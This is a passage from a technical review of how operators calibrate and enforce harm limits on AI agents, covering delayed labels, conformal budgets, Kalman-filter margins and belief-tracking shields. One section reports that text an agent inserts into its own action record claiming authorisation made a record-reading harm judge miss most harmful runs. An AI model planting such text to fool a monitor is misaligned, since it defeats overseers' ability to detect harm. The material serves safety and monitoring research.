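Like a constraint learned from labelled histories, CARB treats an episode as safe if it is labelled before its harm appears. Yu and colleagues did not test this case, but its effect follows from their theorem. Suppose each harmful episode has a probability s of showing its harm by the time of labelling, whatever else happened in it. CARB then keeps the visible harm within α, which allows true harm of up to α/s. For example, if half the harm is visible, a 5% budget allows true harm of up to 10%.

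An operator who knows s can calibrate with a budget of α × s, or 2.5% in this example. The budget must be at least 1/(n + 1), so the smaller budget requires at least 39 episodes instead of 19. If none of the harm is visible yet, s is zero and no adjustment works.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate only on episodes old enough for nearly all harm to have appeared. The operator must select these episodes by age alone. Including recent episodes that have already shown harm would overstate the risk if the other recent episodes were left out, and understate it if they were counted as safe.

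Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) combines risk control with weights that correct for incomplete follow-up. Suppose 10% of an agent's episodes cause harm that always appears on day 10, and 80% of the logged episodes are at least 10 days old. Of 100 logged episodes, about 8 will show harm, and weighting each of those by 1/0.8, or 1.25, restores the correct count of 10. The weights are valid only if the length of follow-up is unrelated to the risk, given what the operator has recorded, and they can't correct for harm that nobody would ever observe.

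Other methods keep adjusting the threshold as labels arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends a guarantee to labels that arrive up to D rounds late, but terms in the guarantee become D times larger, and the method discards labels that arrive later. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of up to n rounds by running n copies of its algorithm in rotation. Each copy learns from only 1/n of the data, so the bound on excess loss grows with the cube root of n and doubles for an eight-round delay. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses settings where an operator can follow up only a limited number of cases at once.

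These results are about prediction, and nobody appears to have tested them on the accumulated harm of agents. They also tend to guarantee that errors average out in the long run, which is of little use if the harm is permanent. If an agent completes 100 episodes a day and labels take 30 days to arrive, it will complete 3,000 episodes before the first correction. If 10% of those episodes cause harm instead of the permitted 5%, there will be 150 extra harmful episodes.

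Another difficulty with waiting for labels is that the agent, its users or its tools may change in the meantime. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that late information should be judged by whether it is still useful for the case at hand. Even complete logs from before a model update may not describe the current agent.

CASEL's ledger charges actions for predicted harm before any harm appears, so it is less exposed to delay at the moment of action. But its estimates of the probability of failure come from labelled records. If those records missed half the harm, the estimates would be about half what they should be. Zhang and colleagues simulated that error in the version without the ledger, and the share of runs with a seriously harmful action rose from 7.02% to 16.6%.

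Training a model to forecast harm avoids some of the waiting. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) simulated complete runs, cut them off part-way and trained a guard to predict what would happen next before judging whether the run was safe. Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 7.1% of cases with this guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with none. On the benchmark for long-term planning, the rate was 7.5%, compared with 21.1% for a version trained without forecasting. But a language model wrote all the training labels from simulated runs, so the guard can predict only harm that the simulation includes. The guard also outputs a category, such as safe or unsafe, whereas a ledger needs an upper bound on expected harm.

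CARB is also limited when harm builds up over many episodes. If each of the email agent's daily runs counts as an episode, harm can build up without any single run causing a breach. To account for this, the operator would have to treat a longer period, such as two weeks, as one episode. Collecting 99 two-week episodes from one agent would take nearly four years.

### Looking for harm outside the action record

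Some harm is missed because the person or program labelling the episode looks in the wrong place. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares two language-model judges. One reads the record of the agent's actions and its final message. The other cannot see that record but can inspect the files, browser data or other parts of the environment that the agent worked on.

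Both judges gave a verdict on 127 episodes in which harm had occurred. Both detected the harm in 66 of them, only the judge that inspected the environment detected it in 33, only the judge that read the record detected it in 10, and neither detected it in 18. In one case that only the environment revealed, an agent had replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, which appeared in the record as an ordinary write. In most of the 10 cases that only the record revealed, the agent had followed a harmful instruction without changing anything.

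These misses affect calibration in the same way as late labels. The record alone revealed harm in 60% of the episodes, so a gate calibrated on it with a 5% budget could permit about 8.4%. Flagging an episode when either judge reports harm raises the detection rate to 86% and lowers this to 5.8%. These figures are only illustrative, because the harms came from benchmarks and rates in real use may differ.

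Using both judges improved coverage but raised more false alarms. On 86 harmless episodes, the judge that read the record raised 6 false alarms, and the two together raised 15. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence was not a good substitute for using two. On the benchmark with human labels, that single judge found 69% of the harm, compared with 77% for the two separate judges. It also made about half as many tool calls as the judge that saw only the environment.

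The record is also easier to manipulate, since the agent writes part of it. When Setia and colleagues added text describing the task as authorised, the judge that read the record caught 1 of 6 harmful runs, down from 4, although the agent's actions and their results were the same. The other judge caught all 6 with and without the added text. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

Inspecting the environment can still miss delayed harm. In one episode, an agent installed a program to record keystrokes, and the judge found nothing because the effect had not yet appeared. In another, the judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. An operator can reduce both problems by saving a copy of the environment before each episode and inspecting the environment again after the longest plausible delay. Until that second inspection, the episode's label is provisional,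 and the operator shouldn't count the episode as safe.

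## Allowing for error in the estimated state

Like a harm ledger, a model-based cap can fail if its estimates are right only on average. The email agent's cap was calculated as if each day's complaint reading were exact, but a reading based on a sample of recipients may be well below the true load. In that case, the operator needs both an estimate of the load and a figure for how far off it could be.

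### Combining a prediction with a reading

The operator can predict today's load from yesterday's estimate and the log of past batches, or can rely on today's reading. Both are wrong to some extent, for unrelated reasons. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, show that the best weighted average gives each source a weight inversely proportional to its variance, which is the average squared size of its random error. Even the poorer source deserves some weight. A Kalman filter, a method that dates from 1960, repeats this averaging at every step:

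Prediction: m(t) = ρ x̂(t−1) + u(t−3)

Correction: x̂(t) = m(t) + K (z(t) − m(t))

Here x̂ is the estimate, m the prediction and z the reading. The weight K is V/(V + R), where V is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the reading. The filter also computes the variance of its error. Each prediction multiplies this variance by ρ² and adds the variance of the day's random disturbances, and each correction multiplies the result by 1 − K.

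Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 change the email agent's load each day, and readings have an error with a standard deviation of 2. K then settles at 0.31. If the model predicts a load of 4 and the reading is 7, the estimate is 4.93. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.11, compared with 1.34 for the prediction alone and 2 for the reading alone.

### From error to safety margin

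The usual safety margin is the standard deviation of the error times a multiplier from the normal distribution. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024) uses this form for systems with noisy measurements. For 95% confidence the multiplier is 1.645, because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time.

A batch sent today adds to the load three days from now, so the margin has to cover the error of a three-day forecast. In the example, that error has a standard deviation of 1.54 and the margin is 2.53. If the agent sent 1.5 units on each of the last two days and today's estimated load is 4.93, the forecast load from past actions on day t+3 is 4.68. The agent could then send 5.32 units under the cap without the margin, but only 2.78 with it.

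Better readings would help little. Perfect readings would reduce the margin only to 2.36, and no readings would raise it only to 2.74. Most of the uncertainty comes from disturbances over the next three days, which today's reading gives no information about. Because this load fades so quickly, readings would matter even less with a longer delay.

### How long a cap can work without readings

Readings matter much more if the load doesn't fade. Suppose the operator knows that the load is zero today, the agent sends nothing, and no further readings arrive. Count the load relative to its usual background level, so that it can fall below zero. After n days, the 95% margin is

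1.645 × √(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

| Carry-over factor | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 12 | Day 37 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off at 2.74 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 10.01 | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 122 | Grows ever faster |

With ρ = 0.8, old disturbances fade as new ones arrive, and 7.26 of the permitted 10 always remains available. The operator can therefore cap the load indefinitely without measuring it, although a steady daily batch has to shrink from 2 units to 1.45. With ρ = 1, disturbances never fade, and the margin exceeds the threshold of 10 on day 37. With ρ = 1.1, the load amplifies itself, and the margin exceeds the threshold on day 12. Because batches take three days to have an effect, the cap would already permit nothing on day 34 with ρ = 1 and on day 9 with ρ = 1.1.

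A persistent or self-amplifying load therefore needs a reading by a date that the operator can calculate in advance. Each reading determines the date of the next. If an exact reading shows a load of 6 with ρ = 1, 4 units of room remain, and the margin exceeds 4 on the sixth day. However, readings don't lower the load. If the load has reached 9.9 and doesn't fade, the operator needs a way to remove it, because holding the agent back only stops the agent from adding more.

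Fading has to be fast enough relative to the disturbances. With ρ = 0.99, the margin would pass 10 on day 67. Even with ρ = 0.8, the margin would leave no room if the daily disturbances had a standard deviation of 3.65 or more.

Control theorists have studied systems that lose some readings at random. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) gives a theorem that an unstable system has a critical arrival rate for observations, below which the average error grows without bound. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) describes the same threshold as a share of lost observations. For a single load with ρ = 1.1, each missed day multiplies the existing error variance by 1.21, so its average stays bounded only if fewer than 1/1.21, or about 83%, of the daily readings go missing, and even a bounded error can be too large for a threshold of 10.

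### When the carry-over factor is wrong

These margins cover random errors, which are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A wrong model produces errors in the same direction every time. For example, if ρ is 0.9 instead of 0.8, 2 units a day produce a load of 20 in every run, so the average of a thousand runs is also 20. Pei and colleagues make the same distinction for instruments, noting that averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. The usual Kalman filter assumes that the instruments have no systematic error.

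A margin for random error does not correct for using the wrong factor. With the margin of 2.74, the agent would send 1.45 units a day, and the load would still rise to 14.5.

An operator can detect the mistake from the readings, because the gap between reading and prediction should average zero if the model is right. Suppose the agent keeps sending 2 units a day and the filter from the earlier example assumes that 0.8 of the load remains each day, when the true fraction is 0.9. The estimate eventually settles at about 16.9, with a stated standard deviation of 1.11, although the true load is 20. By then, readings exceed predictions by an average of 4.5, so an operator who tracks the gap would almost certainly notice the problem.

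But the operator would probably not notice this evidence before the breach. If the load starts at zero, it passes 10 on the seventh day of complaints. Over those seven days, the wrong factor raises the average gap by only 0.83, while chance alone gives that average a standard deviation of 0.91.

It is safer to treat the two kinds of error separately. The operator first assumes the slowest plausible fading, then adds a margin for random disturbances, calculated with the same ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the margin is 3.77, which leaves 6.23 for the agent's own emails, or 0.62 units a day. That is less than a third of the 2 units a day that would be safe if the operator knew that ρ was 0.8 and that there were no disturbances.

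### When the delay is unknown

A wrong delay is also a systematic error, because it shifts the timing of every predicted effect in the same direction. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (Kim, Daş and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that starts with a range of delays certain to contain the true one and narrows it while the system runs. The software simulates the recent past under different candidate delays and discards those whose results differ from the measured state by more than a calculated error bound. The range therefore never grows, and it always contains the true delay if the error bound is valid.

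The remaining range determines the safety margin. If D is the true delay and D̂ the estimate, the command that is taking effect differs from the one that the software assumes by at most

(fastest rate of change of the command) × (largest possible value of |D − D̂|)

Kim and colleagues use this to calculate how far the predicted state could be from the true one. They add the distance the system could travel during the uncertain part of the delay.

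Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of one truck following another, with delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A controller that kept its initial error bound stayed an average of 4.39 units inside the safety limit, while one that narrowed the bound stayed 0.51 units inside. The second truck could therefore follow more closely without breaking the limit. These averages imply an 88% reduction in unused distance, although the reported figure is 99.78%. The method assumes a constant delay and an accurate model of everything else.

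The range also stops narrowing while the command stays constant. An email agent that has long sent 2 units a day has a load of 10 whether complaints take two days or four, so its readings don't help estimate the delay. For the same reason, a wrong delay does no harm until the batch size changes. An operator who can't measure the delay can limit how quickly the batch size changes. If it can change by at most 0.2 units a day, a one-day error in the delay can shift the predicted load by at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit.

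### Daily confidence and whole-run confidence

A 95% margin for each day allows a 5% chance of a breach that day. If the agent keeps the predicted load at 7.26 for 30 days, the load will exceed the threshold on an average of 1.5 days. If breaches on different days were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Because the load carries over, breaches tend to fall on neighbouring days, which lowers the chance to roughly one in two, still far above the 5% an operator might have thought they were accepting over the 30 days.

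*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that uses the same arithmetic. Its shield permits an action only if the chance of later reaching an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards, is at most λ. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. If λ is 5%, the bound over 30 steps is 79%. The theorem requires that the agent sees its state perfectly and never gets stuck.

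By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one breach during a run can't exceed the sum of the daily probabilities, however the days depend on one another. The operator can therefore keep the 30-day risk within 5% by allowing a risk of 5%/30, or 0.17%, each day. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.94 and the margin from 2.74 to 4.89, so a steady batch falls from 1.45 units a day to 1.02.

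The split can be unequal. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) notes that a fixed split is often too cautious, and calculates the split together with the controller's response to disturbances. If the email agent has one busy week, the operator could allow 4% of risk for that week and 1% for the other 23 days. The predicted load could then reach 5.78 during the busy week instead of 5.11, but only 4.45 at other times, so the agent would have to cut back before the week ended.

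### What different margins assume and cost

The multiplier of 1.645 is based on normally distributed errors. A Kalman filter can produce a good estimate without them, as Pei and colleagues point out, but the margin's confidence level depends on them. An operator who trusts only the mean and variance can use Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. At 5%, its multiplier is √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36.

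A worst-case margin instead requires a firm limit on each disturbance and adds up the effects of a disturbance of that size every day. Normally distributed disturbances have no such limit. Disturbances spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 also have a standard deviation of 1, and with ρ = 0.8 their effects could add up to at most 1.73 × 5 ≈ 8.66.

The table applies these methods to the email agent without readings, with ρ = 0.8 and a threshold of 10.

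| Margin | What the operator must know | Size | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 95% each day | Errors are normal, with known variance | 2.74 | 7.26 |
| Normal, 95% over 30 days | The same | 4.89 | 5.11 |
| Cantelli, 95% each day | Only the mean and variance | 7.26 | 2.74 |
| Cantelli, 95% over 30 days | Only the mean and variance | 40.8 | None |
| Worst case, every day | No disturbance exceeds 1.73 | 8.66 | 1.34 |
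| Conformal, 95% over 30 days | Errors from at least 19 comparable past runs | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |

Every row also assumes that the carry-over factor is right. Only the worst-case margin rules out a breach entirely, provided the assumed limit holds, and it can be worth using despite its drawbacks if a single breach would be disastrous. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) illustrates the difference for robot arms. A known bound on how fast the disturbance can change gives an absolute guarantee, whereas a bound estimated from recent data gives a guarantee that holds only with a chosen probability.

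### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. To cover a whole run, the operator records the largest error in each past run and ranks these errors. With 99 past runs, the 95th smallest gives a 95% margin for the next run if the runs are exchangeable. A 95% margin requires at least 19 past runs, as does CARB's 5% budget. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives a formula with the same minimum. Nineteen 30-day runs of the email agent would take about 19 months.

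Vogel, Carron and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated pendulum in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025). They allowed a 10% chance of breaking the limits at least once in 100 steps. They used 250 runs to estimate the typical size of the error at each step and another 500 to set the margin. In a version with noisy measurements, the margin covered the whole error in 92.3% of 1,000 new runs, close to the 90% target. Combining Chebyshev's inequality with Boole's would have required a margin of about 49 standard deviations.

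The pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of runs, partly because its target was well away from them. The guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new run, so an unlucky set of past runs can produce a margin that is too small. Vogel and colleagues note that a larger margin can make this rare.

Conformal methods that keep adjusting the margin during operation guarantee safety only on average over time, as they do when labels arrive late. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) points out this weakness and proposes certifying margins from incoming data so that the certificate remains valid whenever the operator checks it.

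Scarbro and colleagues apply conformal prediction to an agent that may misjudge its state. A neural network takes a camera image and produces a set of possible states, which contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. For the email agent, this means calculating the cap from the highest plausible load. Sending nothing is safe for the lower loads too, so the email agent always has an option that adds no harm. An aircraft has no such option, so if the set includes positions on both sides of the centreline, every way of steering may be unsafe for one of them.

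The shield was tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft with 15 possible combinations of position and heading, using 5,500 images to train, calibrate and test the network. The aircraft was generally less likely to leave the taxiway with this shield than with one that relied on a single estimate of its state. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures further, but it enlarged the sets of possible states and made the aircraft more likely to get stuck.

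The conformal guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the shielded agent. Scarbro and colleagues describe calibration data from an agent that chooses actions at random, but a shielded agent takes different actions and so encounters different states. They suggest recalibrating on new data collected with the shield in place, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. An email operator who introduces a new cap faces the same problem, because errors recorded at low loads may not represent those near the threshold.

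Calibration also requires knowing the true state at some point. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) covers the error over a whole run with one conformal bound, but it needs complete measurements of the state beforehand. Vogel and colleagues similarly assume they have samples of the disturbances and the measurement noise. The email operator could meet this condition if the provider released full complaint counts for past campaigns. If nobody has measured the load, the operator has no past errors to rank and must rely on expert bounds.

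## When the estimate is too uncertain to enforce a limit

When the estimate is uncertain enough, a safety margin leaves the agent no room to do anything useful. A smaller margin gives back some room but allows more breaches of the limit. Sometimes no margin can both leave enough room and prevent enough breaches, and the operator has to recognise this and have another plan.

### A test for enforceability

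A limit is unenforceable if either of these conditions holds:

- No useful action is safe enough under every state consistent with the evidence.
- The actions that the limit permits still breach the threshold too often.

In symbols, the first condition means that no useful action a satisfies

Pr(breach | x, a) ≤ δ for every x in X

where X is the set of states consistent with the evidence and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a breach.

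The word "useful" matters because the email agent can always send nothing. Suppose the company gains nothing from batches smaller than 1 unit, complaints never fade, and 2 units are pending. The agent can send a useful batch only if the evidence rules out loads above 7. If the evidence puts the load between 3 and 8, the agent can't send a useful batch, even though the true load may well be 3. A gate that can't distinguish harmful histories from benign ones has the same problem.

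The second condition can hold even when the shield follows every rule, because its model may be wrong or small daily risks may add up over a long run. The operator has to check both conditions together, because a shield can avoid adding to the load by blocking every action, or avoid getting stuck by permitting every action.

### Tracking which states are possible

The simplest shields for hidden states ignore probabilities and keep a list of the states the system could be in. After each action, the shield replaces each state on the list with all the states the action could lead to from there. It then removes any states that could not have produced the new observation.

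Suppose the mail provider publishes only whether the load is above or below 5. If the load is between 0 and 5 today and a batch of 3 starts to draw complaints tomorrow, tomorrow's load will be between 3 and 7. If the provider then reports "above 5", the load must be between 5 and 7. Without the history, the report would show only that the load is above 5.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives an example with a robot on a slippery floor. (A POMDP is a decision problem with a hidden state.) Each move takes the robot forward one cell or, 20% of the time, two. The robot could be in the second or third cell of a row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving forward could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell, so the shield blocks the move.

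To build such a shield, the operator needs to know which changes of state are possible, but not how likely they are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on six simulated tasks. A learning agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. The guarantee holds only if the model includes every change that can happen. If complaints sometimes take five days to arrive and the model allows for only three, the true load may be missing from the list of possible loads.

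A shield designed only to avoid harm can lead the agent into a position where the shield blocks every action. Carr and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that the agent can still reach its goal. The email agent's shield would likewise permit a batch only if the agent could still send useful batches later. This helps only if the agent starts from a position where it can reach its goal while avoiding harm.

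Ignoring probabilities makes these shields very cautious, because a state with a 0.01% probability can block an action just as one with a 49% probability can. The number of possible lists also grows quickly, from 65,535 for a system with 16 states to more than a quadrillion for one with 50. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a large system into parts and built a smaller shield for each, which let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

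Planning software often keeps a random sample of possible states instead of the full list to reduce computation. Sheng and colleagues warn that the sample can miss an unsafe state, so the shield may permit an action it should block. For example, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing a state whose probability is 0.1%.

When observations arrive late, the system could be in more states. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built shields that permit an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation, given the actions taken in the meantime. They also calculated, for each state, the longest delay at which a shield can still guarantee safety.

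In a driving simulator, these shields prevented collisions with another car in every scenario tested. As the delay grew, they braked earlier and for longer. They also switched on and off repeatedly because they guarded against worst-case behaviour by the other car, which often did not occur. In a test with pedestrians, the shield sometimes had no permitted action, but the car never broke the safety rule. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute the lack of a permitted action to rounding positions to a grid.

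### Tracking how likely each state is

A shield that tracks probabilities can permit an action despite a very unlikely danger. But it has to know how often each state produces each observation, and an operator usually has to estimate these rates from a limited number of labelled examples. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, allow for errors in these estimates as follows:

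1. They start with a shield for an agent that sees its state perfectly. This shield lists the safe actions for each state.
2. They use labelled examples to calculate a confidence interval for the rate at which each state produces each observation. If an observation never occurred in 20 examples of a state, its true rate could still be as high as 16.8%. With 200 examples, the upper limit falls to 1.8%.
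3. While the agent runs, the software keeps a set of beliefs instead of one. The set covers every belief that the intervals allow.
4. The new shield permits an action only if the probability that it is on the list of safe actions is at least β under the worst belief in the set.

Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a low and a high complaint load. The software's belief that the load is low starts between 40% and 60%. It then receives an observation, such as a "normal" report, that occurs 70% to 90% of the time when the load is low and 20% to 40% of the time when it is high. The lowest possible updated belief is

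0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

and the highest is 0.871. If a batch is safe only when the load is low, a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate a belief of 0.727 and permit the batch.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the software uses a larger set with a simpler shape. As a result, the shield can block an action that the exact set would permit. On one benchmark, the simplification lowered the calculated probability of safety by at most about 0.05 on average. If an agent gets stuck, the evidence may still be adequate, and the operator may just need a more accurate calculation.

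### What the interval-belief study found

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs per condition. In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to stay near the runway centreline using error-prone image recognition. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid with 50 states but can receive only three observations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Refuel, the agent has to avoid hitting obstacles and running out of fuel, but can't directly observe whether either is about to happen.

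The same kind of trained controller proposed the actions in every test, and the software replaced a blocked action with a random permitted one. A run failed if it reached an unsafe state, was stuck if the shield blocked every action, and was safe if neither happened within 15 to 30 steps. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures.

| What the shield tracks | TaxiNet: failed / stuck / safe (%) | Obstacle: failed / stuck / safe (%) | CartPole: failed / stuck / safe (%) | Refuel: failed / stuck / safe (%) |
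|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Possible states, without probabilities | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Not feasible |
| One belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| A sample of beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| The full set of beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

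TaxiNet fails the enforceability test if an operator needs most runs to finish and few to fail. No runs finished under the two shields with failure rates below 10%, and at least a quarter of runs failed under each of the other three. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that the remaining failures come mainly from the task itself, since a shield can't recover information that the sensor never supplied.

On Obstacle, tracking the full set of beliefs instead of just one cut failures from 16% to 5.5%, but the agent finished safely less than half as often. On CartPole, by contrast, each observation nearly identifies the state, so the simplest shield did about as well as the others.

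In Refuel, the limit is practical for an operator who can accept a 3% failure rate, and much less so for one who can't. The best of the shields with no failures in 200 runs was stuck in 84% of them, and its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%. At a much lower threshold, β = 0.5, the shield that used only the latest observation failed in 3% of runs and finished safely in the other 97%. At such a low threshold, much of this result may be due to the trained controller.

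Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β and picked the best one for each shield using the same runs they reported, which makes the results look slightly better than they would in new runs. On TaxiNet, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 should have made the strictest shield safer, but failures rose from 25.5% to 34%. Scarbro and Mangal also tested TaxiNet with observation errors chosen to cause as many failures as possible. The strictest shield then failed in 27% of runs, got stuck in 34.5% and finished safely in 38.5%. The shield with one belief failed more often (37.5%) but also finished safely more often (48.5%).

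They also tested the conformal shield from the earlier taxiing study on that study's simulated images. At its strictest setting, it failed in 12.5% of runs and was stuck in 85.5%. The shield with the full set of beliefs failed in 32% and was stuck in 46%. Neither result would satisfy an operator who needs the aircraft to reach its destination.

### Why the guarantee weakens over a long run

The interval-belief shield comes with a guarantee for a run of H steps. At each step, the chosen action is on the list of safe actions with probability at least β. If it is, the system stays in its safe set of states with probability at least γ. The probability of staying safe for one step is therefore at least βγ, and for the whole run it is at least

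(βγ)^H

In all four tasks γ was 1, because the listed actions never led out of the safe set when the agent knew its true state. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. At that setting, 66% of TaxiNet runs did not fail. On Obstacle, the guarantee over 25 steps was 0.28, and 94% of runs did not fail. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which is a minimum, but an operator who needs assurance before deployment can rely only on that minimum. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, β would have to be 0.9974, which would make the shield block more often.

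The guarantee also requires every true observation rate to lie within its interval, and TaxiNet has 256 such rates. To be 95% sure of all 256 by adding up the risks of each interval being wrong, the operator would need about 99.98% confidence in each, which means wider intervals or more data. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent always takes a permitted action, so it doesn't cover what happens after the agent gets stuck.

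Small risks add up even when the agent can see its state, so a shield has to track the risks already taken. If the acceptable total is 10% and the agent faces two decisions that each carry a 6% risk, it can take either risk but not both.

Memory alone doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and never interfere with an agent that meets that limit. In the paper's example, chance sends the agent to one of two places, and in each it can act safely or cause certain harm. The acceptable total risk is 50%. An agent that would cause harm in only one of the places meets the limit, whichever place that is. But the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the place it didn't reach. If the shield permits the harmful action in both places,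 an agent that would take it in both is certain to cause harm.

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that keep a running total of the agent's risk. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would otherwise act as safely as possible. It adds up the extra risk of each action and permits only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. In their experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weak. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what the agent would have done elsewhere and permits a risk only after the agent has made enough safe choices. Its guarantee is strong, but in practice it permitted only the same actions as a shield that accepts no avoidable risk.

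A third kind of shield decides in advance which risky actions to allow, adding actions until any further addition would break the limit. In the two-place example, it would allow the harmful action in one place and block it in the other. This shield keeps the strong guarantee and permits more actions, but building it can require a large record of past situations and actions.

### Warning signs

An operator can often see a limit becoming unenforceable before the agent is completely stuck, first by comparing the margin with the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the carry-over factor is 0.8, sending 1 unit a day takes up 5 units of room. If the company needs to send at least 1 unit a day, the limit becomes unenforceable when the margin passes 5, well before it reaches the threshold.

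Frequent blocking can mean that the agent keeps proposing dangerous actions or that the shield's estimate of the load is too uncertain. The operator can recheck each blocked action using the best estimate and no margin. If most of them would then pass, uncertainty is the main cause. Recording the number of days on which the shield permits no useful batch also helps, since an agent that proposes ten oversized batches a day may still be able to send a smaller one.

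Predictions that keep missing in the same direction suggest that the model is wrong. If a Kalman filter's model is right, each reading is equally likely to be above or below its prediction, and successive misses are independent. The chance that a given eight readings in a row are all above their predictions is then 1 in 256. An operator who checks for such a run every day would still get a false alarm in about 5% of 30-day periods. A real alarm can also come too late, as it probably would in the earlier example with the wrong carry-over factor.

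Each observation needs a deadline. Without one, the software may treat a missing complaint report as a report of no complaints. The deadline should be shorter when the load is near the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 10, complaints never fade, and staff send up to half a unit a day without logging it. Even if the agent sends nothing, the load could reach the threshold on the eighth day after a reading of 6, or on the fourth day after a reading of 8.

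### Stopping, waiting and returning to a fixed limit

When a limit becomes unenforceable, the operator can turn the shield off so that work continues, but this risks safety violations, especially if done suddenly. Carr and colleagues tested this with agents that had trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes. The agents broke the safety rule in an average of 1,867 episodes when the shield was removed suddenly, compared with 27 when it was phased out gradually. Even gradual removal is suitable only where a few violations are acceptable.

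Stopping the agent is usually safer, but it has no effect on pending batches, and it fails if the load grows by itself. With a carry-over factor of 1.1, a load of 8 passes 10 on the third day without any new emails. The interval-belief study doesn't show whether stopping would have been safe, because it recorded stuck runs as a separate outcome and did not follow them further.

If the load fades, the operator can wait until even the highest possible load is acceptable. With a carry-over factor of 0.8 and nothing pending, a load that could be as high as 20 falls to at most 16, 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2 over the next four days. The agent can resume before the four days are over, because a batch of up to 1.8 units sent after one day won't start to draw complaints until the fourth, when the load will be low enough to allow it.

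The waiting time depends heavily on the carry-over factor. It is 7 days if the factor is 0.9 and 69 days if it is 0.99. If the load never fades, waiting won't make it acceptable. Waiting also fails if others keep adding to the load. If the company's staff send 2 units a day, the load will fall toward 10 but never below it.

For the same reason, returning to a worst-case fixed limit may not be enough, because it keeps a low load from passing the threshold but doesn't necessarily bring a high one back down. An agent that starts with a load of 20 and immediately sends 2 units a day will stay above 10 indefinitely. The operator should wait for the load to fall before applying the fixed limit. This works well when the readings have become unreliable, but not when the response curve is in doubt.

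### Paying for an observation or asking a person

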